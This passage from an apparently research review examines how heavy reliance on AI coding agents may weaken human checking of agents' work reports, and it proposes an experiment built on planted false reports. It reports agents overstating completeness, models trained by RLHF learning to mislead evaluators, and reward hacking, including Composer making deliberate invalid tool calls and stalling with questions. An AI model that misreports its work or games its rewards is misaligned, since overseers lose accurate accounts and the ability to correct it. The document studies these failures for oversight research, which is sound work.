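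| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so the high scorers may have been more eager to learn. Still, the lowest scores came from people who kept asking the AI to fix or confirm their work. A user who responds to every doubtful report by asking the agent whether it is sure may similarly never learn how to check such a report.

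An agent leaves the user even less to do than a chat assistant. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. They randomly gave each student either an agent that edited the student's code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent group built more accurate pages but did much worse on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. The agent had shown students its edits and summarised its work, in effect giving them short work reports, but these did not make up for not having written the code.

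This doesn't mean that the students' ability to check the code was equally weak. They answered mostly from memory, whereas someone checking a report can look things up. Agent users also did worse on only three of the four question types. The exception was predicting how the page would change if a piece of code changed, which is the type closest to working out what a test would reveal.

The amount of thinking people do for themselves may matter more than how often they use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people logic puzzles in three stages. Some could buy hints, which were always correct, but only during the 20-minute middle stage. The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without hints, 1.66 in the group with expensive hints and 1.32 in the group with cheap ones, though the evidence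 that people with cheap hints improved less is weak. Gains were larger among people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help. Once the researchers accounted for this, the number of hints made no clear difference.

Readers can't tell from finished work who has learned less. Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025, that two people can produce the same AI-assisted output when one used AI to practise and the other used it to avoid practising. Short experiments also can't show how many people are learning less. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled studies can measure learning but not at the scale on which people use AI, and the usage records that do cover that scale don't measure learning.

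### Do experts lose skills they already have?

Researchers can show that people have lost a skill only by studying people who already had it. The best-known attempt comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021, then used it on some days and not others. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage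 points.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the free slots from their waiting lists, so their caseload rose from 795 to 1,382. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for haste or for differences they hadn't recorded. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which we would expect if those centres had merely had an unusually good few months beforehand (regression to the mean).

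The results with AI switched on are another reason for doubt. In those colonoscopies, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. Perhaps using AI had dulled their attention so much that its help didn't make up for it, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Data from the same months on similar doctors who never had AI would have helped settle this.

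Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and three months is a short time to lose the ability to recognize an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors become less motivated and less focused when the AI is off. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest "skill reallocation", in which doctors may shift their effort to other parts of the examination. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, because it recorded what doctors found and not how they searched. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues said they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive conclusions.

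A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma (Poland) or at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (Norway).

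| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any lapse in the Norwegian doctors' attention may have worn off. The Norwegian result is also imprecise, since the 95% interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Because this trial also compared the same doctors before and after, other changes could have hidden a loss. For example, the less experienced doctors had gained well over a year of practice by the final phase.

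*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, also found no decline in detection when doctors performed colonoscopies without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas even improved. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, notes that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI than with it. AI may have drawn their attention to trivial growths. A change like this may not show up in an overall detection rate. A user of a coding agent might likewise catch more miscounted to-do lists and fewer false claims that a fix is live, with no change in the total.

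### Do people know when they understand less?

Users who don't realize that they can't judge a claim may do a useless check and feel reassured, instead of asking someone who can judge it. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) cites an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI improved people's performance but made them overconfident about their own accuracy.

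In the coding studies, however, people seemed to notice that they had learned less. Shen and Tamkin's AI group rated their own learning lower than the other group did. The agent users studied by Balepur and colleagues said they understood their code less well, but they still preferred the agent. Their ratings of their understanding tended to match how well they actually understood the code.

These findings are compatible, because people can sense that they understand a program poorly without knowing which of their beliefs about it are wrong. A user might admit to not really knowing how the code works and still feel sure that the agent has fixed the bug. Confidence in the particular claim matters more for catching misreports, and the developers in the silent-fault experiment were almost as confident when they had missed a fault as when they had fixed one.

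Other people can misjudge a user's ability too. Wu and colleagues used people's speed during the hint period to predict their later speed without hints. The predictions were too high for people who had used hints and slightly too low for the rest. In the web-page experiment, novices with an agent built pages as accurate as those of more knowledgeable students but understood their pages less. A manager who chose reviewers by the quality of their AI-assisted work could easily pick someone who can't check that work.

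### What experience with AI can teach

People who delegate may also gain a skill. After reading hundreds of reports, a user may learn that a particular agent tends to update one form and forget another, or that it calls a feature finished when only the layout exists. This knowledge is more about the agent than about programming, so delegating would build it. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of AI-assisted software development, found that fluency in working with AI appeared to be a distinct skill that seniority did not reliably predict. This is limited support, because someone can be good at directing an agent and still believe its false reports.

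Medicine provides a more direct example of people learning from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures when working independently. The study included only six doctors, so the result could easily reflect differences between the individuals. De Jong also cites research on chess players, who improved or stagnated depending on how they chose to use AI feedback.

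A doctor can look at the spot the AI has marked and judge whether it is a polyp. A false work report has no such mark, and the user can learn from it only after discovering that it was false. Experience should therefore teach people most about visible failures, such as a missing dropdown, and little about unread files. This fits the silent-fault experiment, in which feedback seemed to help people but frequent use of agents did not.

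What users learn in one situation may also not carry over to others. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 always admitted that a requested document didn't exist but often hid that its file reader was broken. A user who had seen only the admissions would have learned to trust it too much.

### Which false claims would get past a less skilled user

Some checks, such as counting the opened files in the log, need almost no expertise. Others demand much more.

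| Claim in the report | A check that could expose it | What the user has to know |
|---|---|---|
| "I read all 40 files" | Compare the list with the files opened in the log | Where the log is and how it records an opened file |
| "All tests pass" | Find the last test run and look for later edits | That a result may not hold once the code changes |
| "The tests show that refunds work" | Look for a test that issues a refund and checks the amount | How to read a test and how refunds should work |
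| "The audio component caused the silence" | Look for evidence that rules out other causes | How the program produces sound |

Weaker programming skill would mainly make it harder to spot false claims like the last two, about whether the work is right or why something failed. It should matter less for claims about what the agent did, which make up most of the claims in agents' reports. Even these can take some knowledge to check, as with the compiled files in the payments review. For the simplest claims, the larger danger is that nobody checks them.

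The people most at risk are probably those learning a new language, library or codebase through an agent, since the best experiments show that they learn less. For experienced users working in a field they know, the colonoscopy studies don't settle whether skill declines. We also can't use a four-point gap on a quiz to estimate how many misreports people would miss. A user who has forgotten how to read the refund tests could still issue a refund and check whether the amount is right.

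## How could capability, reliance and weaker oversight feed one another?

Suppose a coding agent improves, and developers give it more of their work. They have more reports to read, so they check a smaller share. They also write less code themselves, so they may slowly get worse at checking. They notice fewer misreports, so the agent looks more dependable than it is, and they give it still more work. If this cycle repeats, oversight could keep weakening without anyone deciding to weaken it.

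Nobody has tested this loop as a whole, and the evidence for its links is uneven.

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A better AI gets more of the work | Shown | Recruiters delegated more to a more accurate AI |
| People who hand over more check a smaller share | Plausible | Reviewers of agents' code approved more and commented less over time, but the code may have improved |
| People who hand over more get worse at checking | Shown in part | Learners gain less skill with AI; studies disagree about experts |
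| People who check less, or less well, catch fewer misreports | Plausible | Poor checks let defects through; nobody has measured this for misreports |
| An AI looks more reliable when people catch fewer of its misreports | Untested | Theoretical models only |
| An AI that looks more reliable gets more work | Plausible | The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was; nobody has tested an AI that only seemed accurate |

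The evidence on checking comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 reviewers of agents' pull requests through 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Reviewers approved the agents' code in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones. Their comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over that period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

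Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers commented less as well as approving more. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, and the study did not measure code quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which analyses what appear to be the same reviews, found that approval rose gradually. Four simple measures of the wording of reviewers' comments showed no change.

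The idea that an AI looks better when people catch fewer of its errors is based on theory. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* models a person who supervises a machine's decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy, and examines whether that person can learn if the machine's recommendations are better than their own. A doctor who follows a machine's advice to skip a biopsy gets no test result to check the advice against. Similarly, a user who accepts a report without reading it gets no evidence against it and may count it as a success.

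### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They assume that a check reveals a misreport 80% of the time, both before and after the agent improves.

| Per week | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 | 200 |
| Misreports | 1 (10%) | 2 (1%) |
| Reports checked | 5 (50%) | 10 (5%) |
| Misreports caught | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Misreports missed | 0.6 | 1.92 |
| Missed misreports as a share of tasks | 6% | 0.96% |

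People who worry about oversight can point out that the number of misreports missed each week more than triples and that the detection rate drops from 40% to 4%. Others can reply that the share of tasks with a missed misreport falls from 6% to about 1%, so any given report is far less likely to mislead, and that the user gets 20 times as much work done.

Which figure matters more depends on how much harm a missed misreport causes. If each one takes two hours to fix, the time spent on fixes rises from 1.2 hours a week to 3.8, which is small compared with 190 extra tasks. But if one missed misreport in a thousand causes a serious outage, a company with 1,000 such users would go from about three outages every five weeks to almost two a week. The company might care more about that increase than about the improvement per task.

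The user in this example now does ten checks a week instead of five, so they haven't become lazy. Most of the increase comes from volume. Tasks grew twentyfold while the misreport rate fell only tenfold, so the number of misreports doubled. If the user had kept checking half the reports, they would still have missed 1.2 misreports a week, and the checks would have taken 33 hours a week at 20 minutes each.

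By the end, the user's skill at spotting misreports has little effect on how many are missed. If the user caught only 40% of the misreports in the reports they checked, instead of 80%, the number missed would rise from 1.92 to 1.96, because 95% of reports go unchecked. The same loss of skill at the start would have raised the number from 0.6 to 0.8.

The user also used to catch a misreport about every two and a half weeks, but now catches one about every three months and misses 24 in the meantime.

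### The oversight paradox

In the best-known version of the loop, relying on AI erodes the skills people need to oversee it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that "capability and oversight risk rise together" because people keep their competence through practice, and a more capable AI takes that practice away. It gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and asks when the lawyer would lose the ability to sense that someone had left out a clause on purpose.

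This updates Bainbridge's argument about industrial operators, with more emphasis on how quickly the systems improve. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best model's score rose from 39% in late 2023 to about 94% in 2026, while human experts score around 65%. A reviewer who could check the work of last year's system may not have time to develop the skills to check this year's.

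The article presents an argument and reports no test of it. It also omits the possibility that a more capable AI may make fewer mistakes for the overseer to catch. Its standard for good oversight is whether the person "could still do the job without the AI", which is too demanding for misreports that a user can expose just by counting files in the log.

Economists have modelled when a company would let its employees' skills fade. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) treats a worker's skill as a reserve for when the AI fails. Keeping the worker involved lowers output now, because the AI is better at the task, but preserves skill for later. As the AI becomes more reliable, the company needs that reserve less often and has less reason to give up output to maintain it. The paper also assumes that people learn most from a system that usually works but sometimes fails, since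 a system that never fails gives them nothing to stay ready for. It describes a related model by Caosun and Aral in which even a decision-maker who looks ahead can rationally adopt AI and end up with less skill, which they call the "augmentation trap".

### Why paying people to check gets expensive

Oversight could also weaken even if workers lose no skill and know exactly how reliable the AI is. When an AI rarely fails, reviewers spend nearly all their effort confirming work that was already right, and an employer has to pay more to keep them checking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox, summarised in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

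Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus for every task whose final result is correct. Checking a task takes effort the reviewer values at $10 and reveals 80% of errors. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a check raises the chance of a correct result by eight percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $125 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a check adds only 0.8 points, and the bonus must be at least $1,250. The reviewer collects this larger bonus on almost every task, including all those the AI got right.

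The employer may then give up on checks that are worth doing. If an unnoticed error costs the company $5,000, a check at the 1% error rate takes $10 of effort and prevents an average of $40 of damage, but the company would have to pay about $1,250 per task to get the check done.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general form of this result. If pay rises in a straight line with accuracy, and the worker values every dollar equally, the expected payment must satisfy

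E[W] ≥ C / p

where W is the payment, p is the AI's error rate and C is a constant that depends on how much effort the employer wants. More elaborate rules can slow the increase but can't stop it. For the same worker, any rule that rewards only accuracy needs a payment that grows at least in proportion to log(1/p). That minimum doubles when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, whereas 1/p grows tenfold.

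The proof assumes that the employer can't see how hard the worker checks and can't impose fines. Both assumptions are less likely to hold when people oversee agents. Software can record whether a reviewer opened the action log, although they may open it without reading it. A developer who has to maintain the code also faces some of the consequences of a missed error, whatever their bonus.

In Yin and colleagues' model, planted errors solve the problem. If the employer plants an error in 5% of tasks and pays only when the reviewer catches one, a $250 bonus makes a check that costs $10 worthwhile. The average payment is then $10 per task, no matter how rarely the AI itself fails. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones.

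The contracting paradox describes only part of the loop, because it doesn't include the AI looking better than it is or people delegating more as a result. It can even weaken the loop. According to Wharton, companies may respond by relying entirely on the AI and accepting occasional failures, but they may also delay adopting it or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

### When careless approvals train the AI

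In the versions above, the loop changes the person or the employer but doesn't affect the AI's honesty. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop that also changes the AI. Developers train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how often users approve of their work. A tired user might approve a plan because it sounds fluent, when an alert user might have read it and rejected it. If developers count such approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make further careless approvals more likely.

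This loop could lower the detection rate even if people checked as often as before, because the remaining misreports would be harder to spot. Mitchell and colleagues call it a "potential" loop and ran no experiment of their own.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide the classic evidence for the training step in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using automatic stand-ins for human approval as the reward. For programs, the stand-in was passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program.

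Training made the models more convincing but barely more correct. Evaluators' approval of programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, and their acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18.3 points. In one version of the reading task, they accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after training, up from 41.0% before. The trained model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators looked for, and some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

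These evaluators were looking for wrong answers and faulty code, not false reports, although the question-answering model did give arguments for its answers, much as an AI does for its work in a report. The models were also far weaker than today's. The experiment covers only half the loop, because the evaluators didn't become more careless as training went on.

A newer test uses an AI judge in place of people. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Google model on maths problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. The model's accuracy rose at first, then fell while its rewards kept rising, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Earning rewards by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well is called reward hacking.

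The model learned to exploit an even weaker judge sooner. This is the closest available evidence that poorer oversight speeds up this kind of training failure. In the full loop, the model's persuasiveness would also weaken the judge over time, but the judge's ability was fixed before each training run, so the experiment could not test this.

The result also suggests that adding a critic could interrupt the loop. When a second copy of the model argued against each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. But the critic needed a word limit, because without one it learned to win with long critiques whether or not the solution was wrong.

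Some companies already train their models on what users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding-tool company Cursor turns users' responses into rewards for its Composer model and can release a new version about every five hours. In one comparison, agents' edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

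Both of those measures would count an unnoticed misreport as a success. A user who believes a false claim that the tests passed will keep the edit and have no reason to complain. The improvements may well reflect better work, but these figures alone can't rule out that faults have become harder to notice.

Composer found ways to exploit its rewards. The developers had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so it learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The developers fixed both problems.

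Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in real use, because users who need working software are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. This is convincing for a missing button, which users would notice, but much less so for a file the agent never read. Jackson and colleagues also expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge the finished outcome. But users may judge long tasks mainly by the agent's report, and the rewards will then depend on whether they believe it.

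### Why the loop might not run

Checking less can be right when misreports become rare, because each check then saves less repair time on average. But the user has to know how rare misreports are. In the worked example, the user makes ten checks a week and catches a misreport every three months. If an update tripled the misreport rate, the user would catch one about every four weeks, and could take months to notice the change.

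A sensible choice for the user can also be a bad one for their employer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who weigh the effort of checking against their own share of the loss if the work fails. In its main illustration, the institution loses twice as much from a failure as the worker does, so some workers rationally skip checks that the institution would want. A slight difference in checking ability can also lead one worker to delegate everything without checking while a colleague checks carefully, and neither result requires bias or misplaced trust.

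Another objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes many actions the user has to track. They add that agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. The first point is stronger for someone watching an agent live than for someone reading its report afterwards, who can take their time. To adapt, people also need to find out what they missed. Participants in the silent-fault experiment did, but most users have nobody to tell them.

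Checking may also be a habit that doesn't depend much on trust, as Pyae suggests for everyday chatbot use. If so, people won't necessarily check an agent less when it looks more reliable. But they can still end up checking a smaller share of its work as the volume grows. If someone always checks five reports a week and the number of weekly tasks grows from ten to 200, the share they check falls from half to 2.5%. Their detection rate would fall even though their trust and routine hadn't changed.

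People monitor a machine more closely after they notice it fail. This is probably the strongest check on the loop between capability, reliance and weaker oversight, and it works well for misreports that cause obvious trouble. It weakens as agents improve, because users see fewer failures. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of agents in a computational biology laboratory, argues that for this reason highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones.

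Finally, better alignment might reduce misreporting faster than people reduce their checking. The harm from less checking is limited, because at worst people miss every misreport. The user in the worked example already misses 60% of misreports at the start. If they stopped checking altogether, they would miss at most two-thirds more, and a 40% cut in misreporting would offset that increase. If a careful team that catches 95% of misreports stopped checking, its misses would rise twentyfold, and misreporting would have to fall by 95% to compensate. If the number of tasks also grew, misreporting would have to fall further in both cases.

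It isn't clear whether misreporting will fall that fast. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of reward hacking by coding agents, found less of it in Anthropic's more capable reasoning models but no significant trend over time across the models it tested. It also couldn't rule out that newer models cheat just as often on harder tasks. Reward hacking isn't the same as misreporting, but in the file-review experiments described earlier, stronger models also misled users less often, mainly because they finished more of the work. If developers use human approval to train models to be honest, careless approvals could undermine the improvement that was supposed to make checking unnecessary.

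### When the loop settles and when it runs on

Whether checking levels off depends partly on how users judge an agent's record. Suppose two people each check half of an agent's reports. 10% of the reports are false, and their checks reveal 80% of misreports. An update then cuts the misreport rate to 5%.

One of them decides how much to check based on the share of their checks that turn up a misreport. That share drops from 8% to 4%, so they halve their checking from 50% of reports to 25%. Their next checks also turn up misreports 4% of the time, so they keep checking 25% of reports.

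The other person sets their checking by the share of all reports, checked or not, in which they find a misreport. That share falls from 4% to 2%, so they also cut their checking to 25%. With half as many checks, they then find misreports in only 1% of reports, so they halve their checking again. Their checking keeps falling towards zero even though the agent still misreports 5% of the time. If the agent went back to misreporting 10% of the time, this person's checking would stop falling but wouldn't recover, whereas the first person would go back to checking half of the reports. Nobody has measured which habit is more common.

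Colleagues can have a similar effect. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated 400 people who could solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. They learned the AI's true quality only by verifying, and got an overly favourable impression when they didn't. With a weak AI and hard tasks, they verified 29% of the time when they weren't influenced by whether others checked. When seeing others accept answers unchecked made them more inclined to do the same, verification fell to as low as 0.2%, although the AI hadn't changed.

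In this simulation, flattering impressions alone didn't end checking, but social pressure nearly did. The decline was smooth, and people ended up checking at the same rate whether they had started out trusting or sceptical, which suggests that checking would recover if the pressure eased. Making checks easier raised verification only from 4% to 12%, while making colleagues' checks highly visible raised it to 100%. The people were simulated and the AI's quality was fixed, so the results show what could happen under Biswas's assumptions, not how likely it is. Biswas expects any real decline to be gradual and so hard to notice, which fits the slow drift in code reviewers' approvals.

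A loss of skill is harder to reverse. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which experts adopt an AI only once it outperforms them. Those who become dependent may keep using it even if its advantage later disappears, because they would now do worse alone. In the model, how fast they can relearn the skill determines whether they can return to working without the AI, and how fast skill fades affects how easily a group becomes dependent.

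In theory, practice can prevent this trap. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) finds that the tipping point disappears if people retain enough skill while working with AI. In *The enrichment paradox* (2026), doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of people's ability, and occasional AI failures strengthen it. Both results depend on how quickly people learn and forget, and nobody has measured either rate for the skill of checking an agent's reports.

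## What experiment could show that reliance lowers detection?

Nobody has yet tested whether weeks of heavy reliance on an AI agent make people worse at noticing its misreports. The question is causal: would the same person catch fewer misreports after several weeks of heavy reliance than after the same weeks of light reliance? As a formula, the effect is

E[Y(heavy) − Y(light)]

Here Y(heavy) is 1 if a person would catch a given misreport after heavy reliance and 0 if they would miss it. Y(light) is defined the same way for light reliance, and E is the average over people and misreports. Each person experiences only one level of reliance over a given period, so researchers never see both values for the same person. But if they assign people to heavy or light reliance at random, the groups will be alike on average at the start, and the difference between their later detection rates estimates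 the effect of heavy reliance.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) is the closest published plan. It describes how to measure what people can still do without AI after using it to check factual claims. In an example study, 552 American adults practised on ten health claims, some with an AI and some without. After a median of eight days, 474 of them judged 16 new claims without the AI's answers. The study measured judgement of health claims, not detection of misreports, but researchers could study detection in the same way, by randomising the practice, waiting, and then testing everyone on new material under the same conditions.

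### How to vary reliance

The most direct way to vary reliance is to assign people to a heavy-reliance or light-reliance group. The heavy group could hand nine of every ten tasks to the agent, while the light group could hand over three and do the other seven without AI.

Programmers may not agree to limit their use of AI. In a study of coding speed, the research organisation METR (2026) randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task that developers submitted. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one developer completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. If researchers supply the tasks, participants can't hold any back, and a light group that still delegates three tasks in ten should be easier to recruit than one with no AI. Researchers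 should also ask people to accept either assignment before they learn which one they have.

Researchers could instead give everyone the same amount of delegated work and vary how often the agent misreports. This would show whether people relax when the AI is better, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did, but not whether they relax as they use it more. People with the worse agent would also get more practice at catching misreports. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI's honesty and people's experience of it changed together, so it is hard to say which of them altered people's checking. After the AI became deceptive, the share of people who consulted it and then checked the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos. Yet over the three rounds, more people also went straight to the AI without watching the relevant part.

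Instead of assigning how much people delegate, the experiment could let them choose and randomly encourage some to delegate more, perhaps with a bonus. If encouragement raised the delegated share by only 20 percentage points, compared with the 60 points between three tasks in ten and nine in ten, the effect on detection would probably be about a third as large, so the experiment would need about nine times as many people. The encouragement might also suggest that the agent is trustworthy, which could change how people check its work even if they delegate no more than before.

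In a crossover experiment, each person relies heavily on AI in one period and lightly in another, in random order, with a break between them. This design comes closest to showing whether the same person detects less when relying more, and it needs fewer people because each person is compared with themselves. However, it works only if the effects of the first period wear off before the second begins. If heavy reliance weakens a skill and the break is too short to restore it, people who started with heavy reliance will still be worse during their light period, and the comparison will understate the loss. The first test may also teach people to look for misreports in the second. Nobody knows how long the break should be, so an experiment with separate groups and assigned shares is a sensible first step.

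### Six weeks of tasks and tests

Before the experiment begins, everyone takes a short programming test and learns how to open and read the agent's action log. Without the log training, people in the light group might miss misreports only because they had seen fewer logs. This stage contains no planted misreports because they could put people on guard.

For the next four weeks, participants do ten small programming tasks a week. The researchers have recorded the agent's runs in advance, so everyone who delegates a task gets the same code, log and report. They have also labelled any misreports, but left the reports as the agent wrote them. Each participant reads 36 reports in total in the heavy group and 12 in the light group. If 37% of the reports contain a misreport, as in the sample that Yang and colleagues labelled, each participant will see about 13 misreports in the heavy group and about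 four in the light group. The researchers don't tell participants which ones they missed, because agents' users rarely find out either.

Extra exposure might therefore make the heavy group better at spotting misreports, which is one reason the result is hard to predict. To separate this effect from the loss of coding practice, a third group could do all the work themselves and also read the agent's 36 reports, though this would take much more of their time.

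In the fifth week, everyone takes the same test. Each person receives 20 reports from the agent, four of them false, while working on a programming task of their own. The test includes this task because older experiments found that people monitored machines well when they had nothing else to do. Participants accept each report or object to it, and if they object, they say which claim is wrong. In the sixth week, participants take a final test in which everyone has to check the reports.

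Checking must take equal effort in both groups. Otherwise, a group with longer logs or a harder-to-use objection form might miss more misreports for reasons unrelated to its past reliance. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 logs from web-browsing agents and found that only about three of the 12 steps in an average log helped to verify the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort.

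### Building a misreport from a true log

Each planted misreport needs a matching accurate report. Researchers can make both by saving a run's log before and after the agent completes a step, then attaching the same report to each log. The report says the step is complete, so it is false for the first log and true for the second.

| Claim in both reports | Log saved early: claim is unsupported or false | Log saved late: claim is true |
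|---|---|---|
| "I reviewed all 40 files" | The agent has opened 25 files | The agent has opened all 40 |
| "All 60 tests pass on the final code" | The last test run came before the last edit | The agent ran the tests again after the edit |
| "The style checker found no problems" | The output shows only that the checker ran | The full output shows no problems |

Each participant sees one of the two versions, chosen at random. Both logs are genuine, and the code is identical because the extra step doesn't change it. The wording is also identical, so if people object more often to the false version, they must have learned something from the log.

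Participants must also be able to see the log. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, asked nine people to judge from text alone whether an AI had followed instructions about how to do its work. This is close to detecting misreports, but the raters had no log to check. The AI had complied in 15 sessions, and the majority verdict was wrong in all of them. That is worse than guessing, so besides lacking evidence, the raters may have shared a mistaken idea of what compliance looks like.

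Some misreports can't have a twin of this kind. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a report that said the agent had pushed its changes to a shared repository, although the log ended with a command that only displayed the repository's status. Letting the agent finish would make the report true, but it would also change what the user receives. In such cases, researchers can keep the unfinished work and write two reports about it, one that admits the gap and one that conceals it. They should analyse these pairs separately from the others, because participants might catch the false report by inspecting the work, or object to the honest one because they wanted the work finished. Asking participants separately whether the report is accurate and whether the work is ready would reduce the second problem.

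The pool should include both kinds of misreport. Yang and colleagues sorted the false claims that users had challenged into 11 subtypes, which could serve as templates. Overstated completeness accounted for 32.4% of the claims and misreported actions for 3.8%, but copying these proportions would overrepresent misreports that users already notice.

Some claims are too debatable to use. In one case from the same study, an agent said that installing packages had created a file, but it hadn't checked. The human labellers accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, while an automatic detector flagged it. Two people should therefore label every claim independently and drop any they can't agree on. Researchers can also borrow a check from Smyth and colleagues, who confirmed that a model looking at the relevant files reported each planted defect and stopped reporting it once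 they removed the defect. In this experiment, a careful reader with the log should object to the false version of a claim and accept the true one.

The code behind most planted misreports should be correct, so that detecting a misreport is not confused with detecting a defect. A few tasks can reverse this by pairing faulty code with an accurate report, such as "I changed the refund calculation, and the supplied tests passed." *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to build such faults. Each of its changes left the existing tests passing but made a dedicated test fail. After two rounds of human review, the reviewers agreed on the descriptions of 468 of the 500 changes. If heavy reliance makes people miss more false reports but no more faulty code, or the reverse, experiments on defects are a poor guide to misreports.

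### What to measure

Researchers should record whether participants opened the log before deciding, whether they reached the relevant entries, and whether they reran anything. General activity is a poor substitute. In the silent-fault experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found that typing and cursor speed didn't distinguish people who fixed a fault from those who missed it. People spent 62% of their time without typing when they fixed the fault, compared with 43% when they missed it, and they may have spent the extra time reading and thinking. Opening the right log entry shows only that someone could have seen the evidence, not that they understood it.

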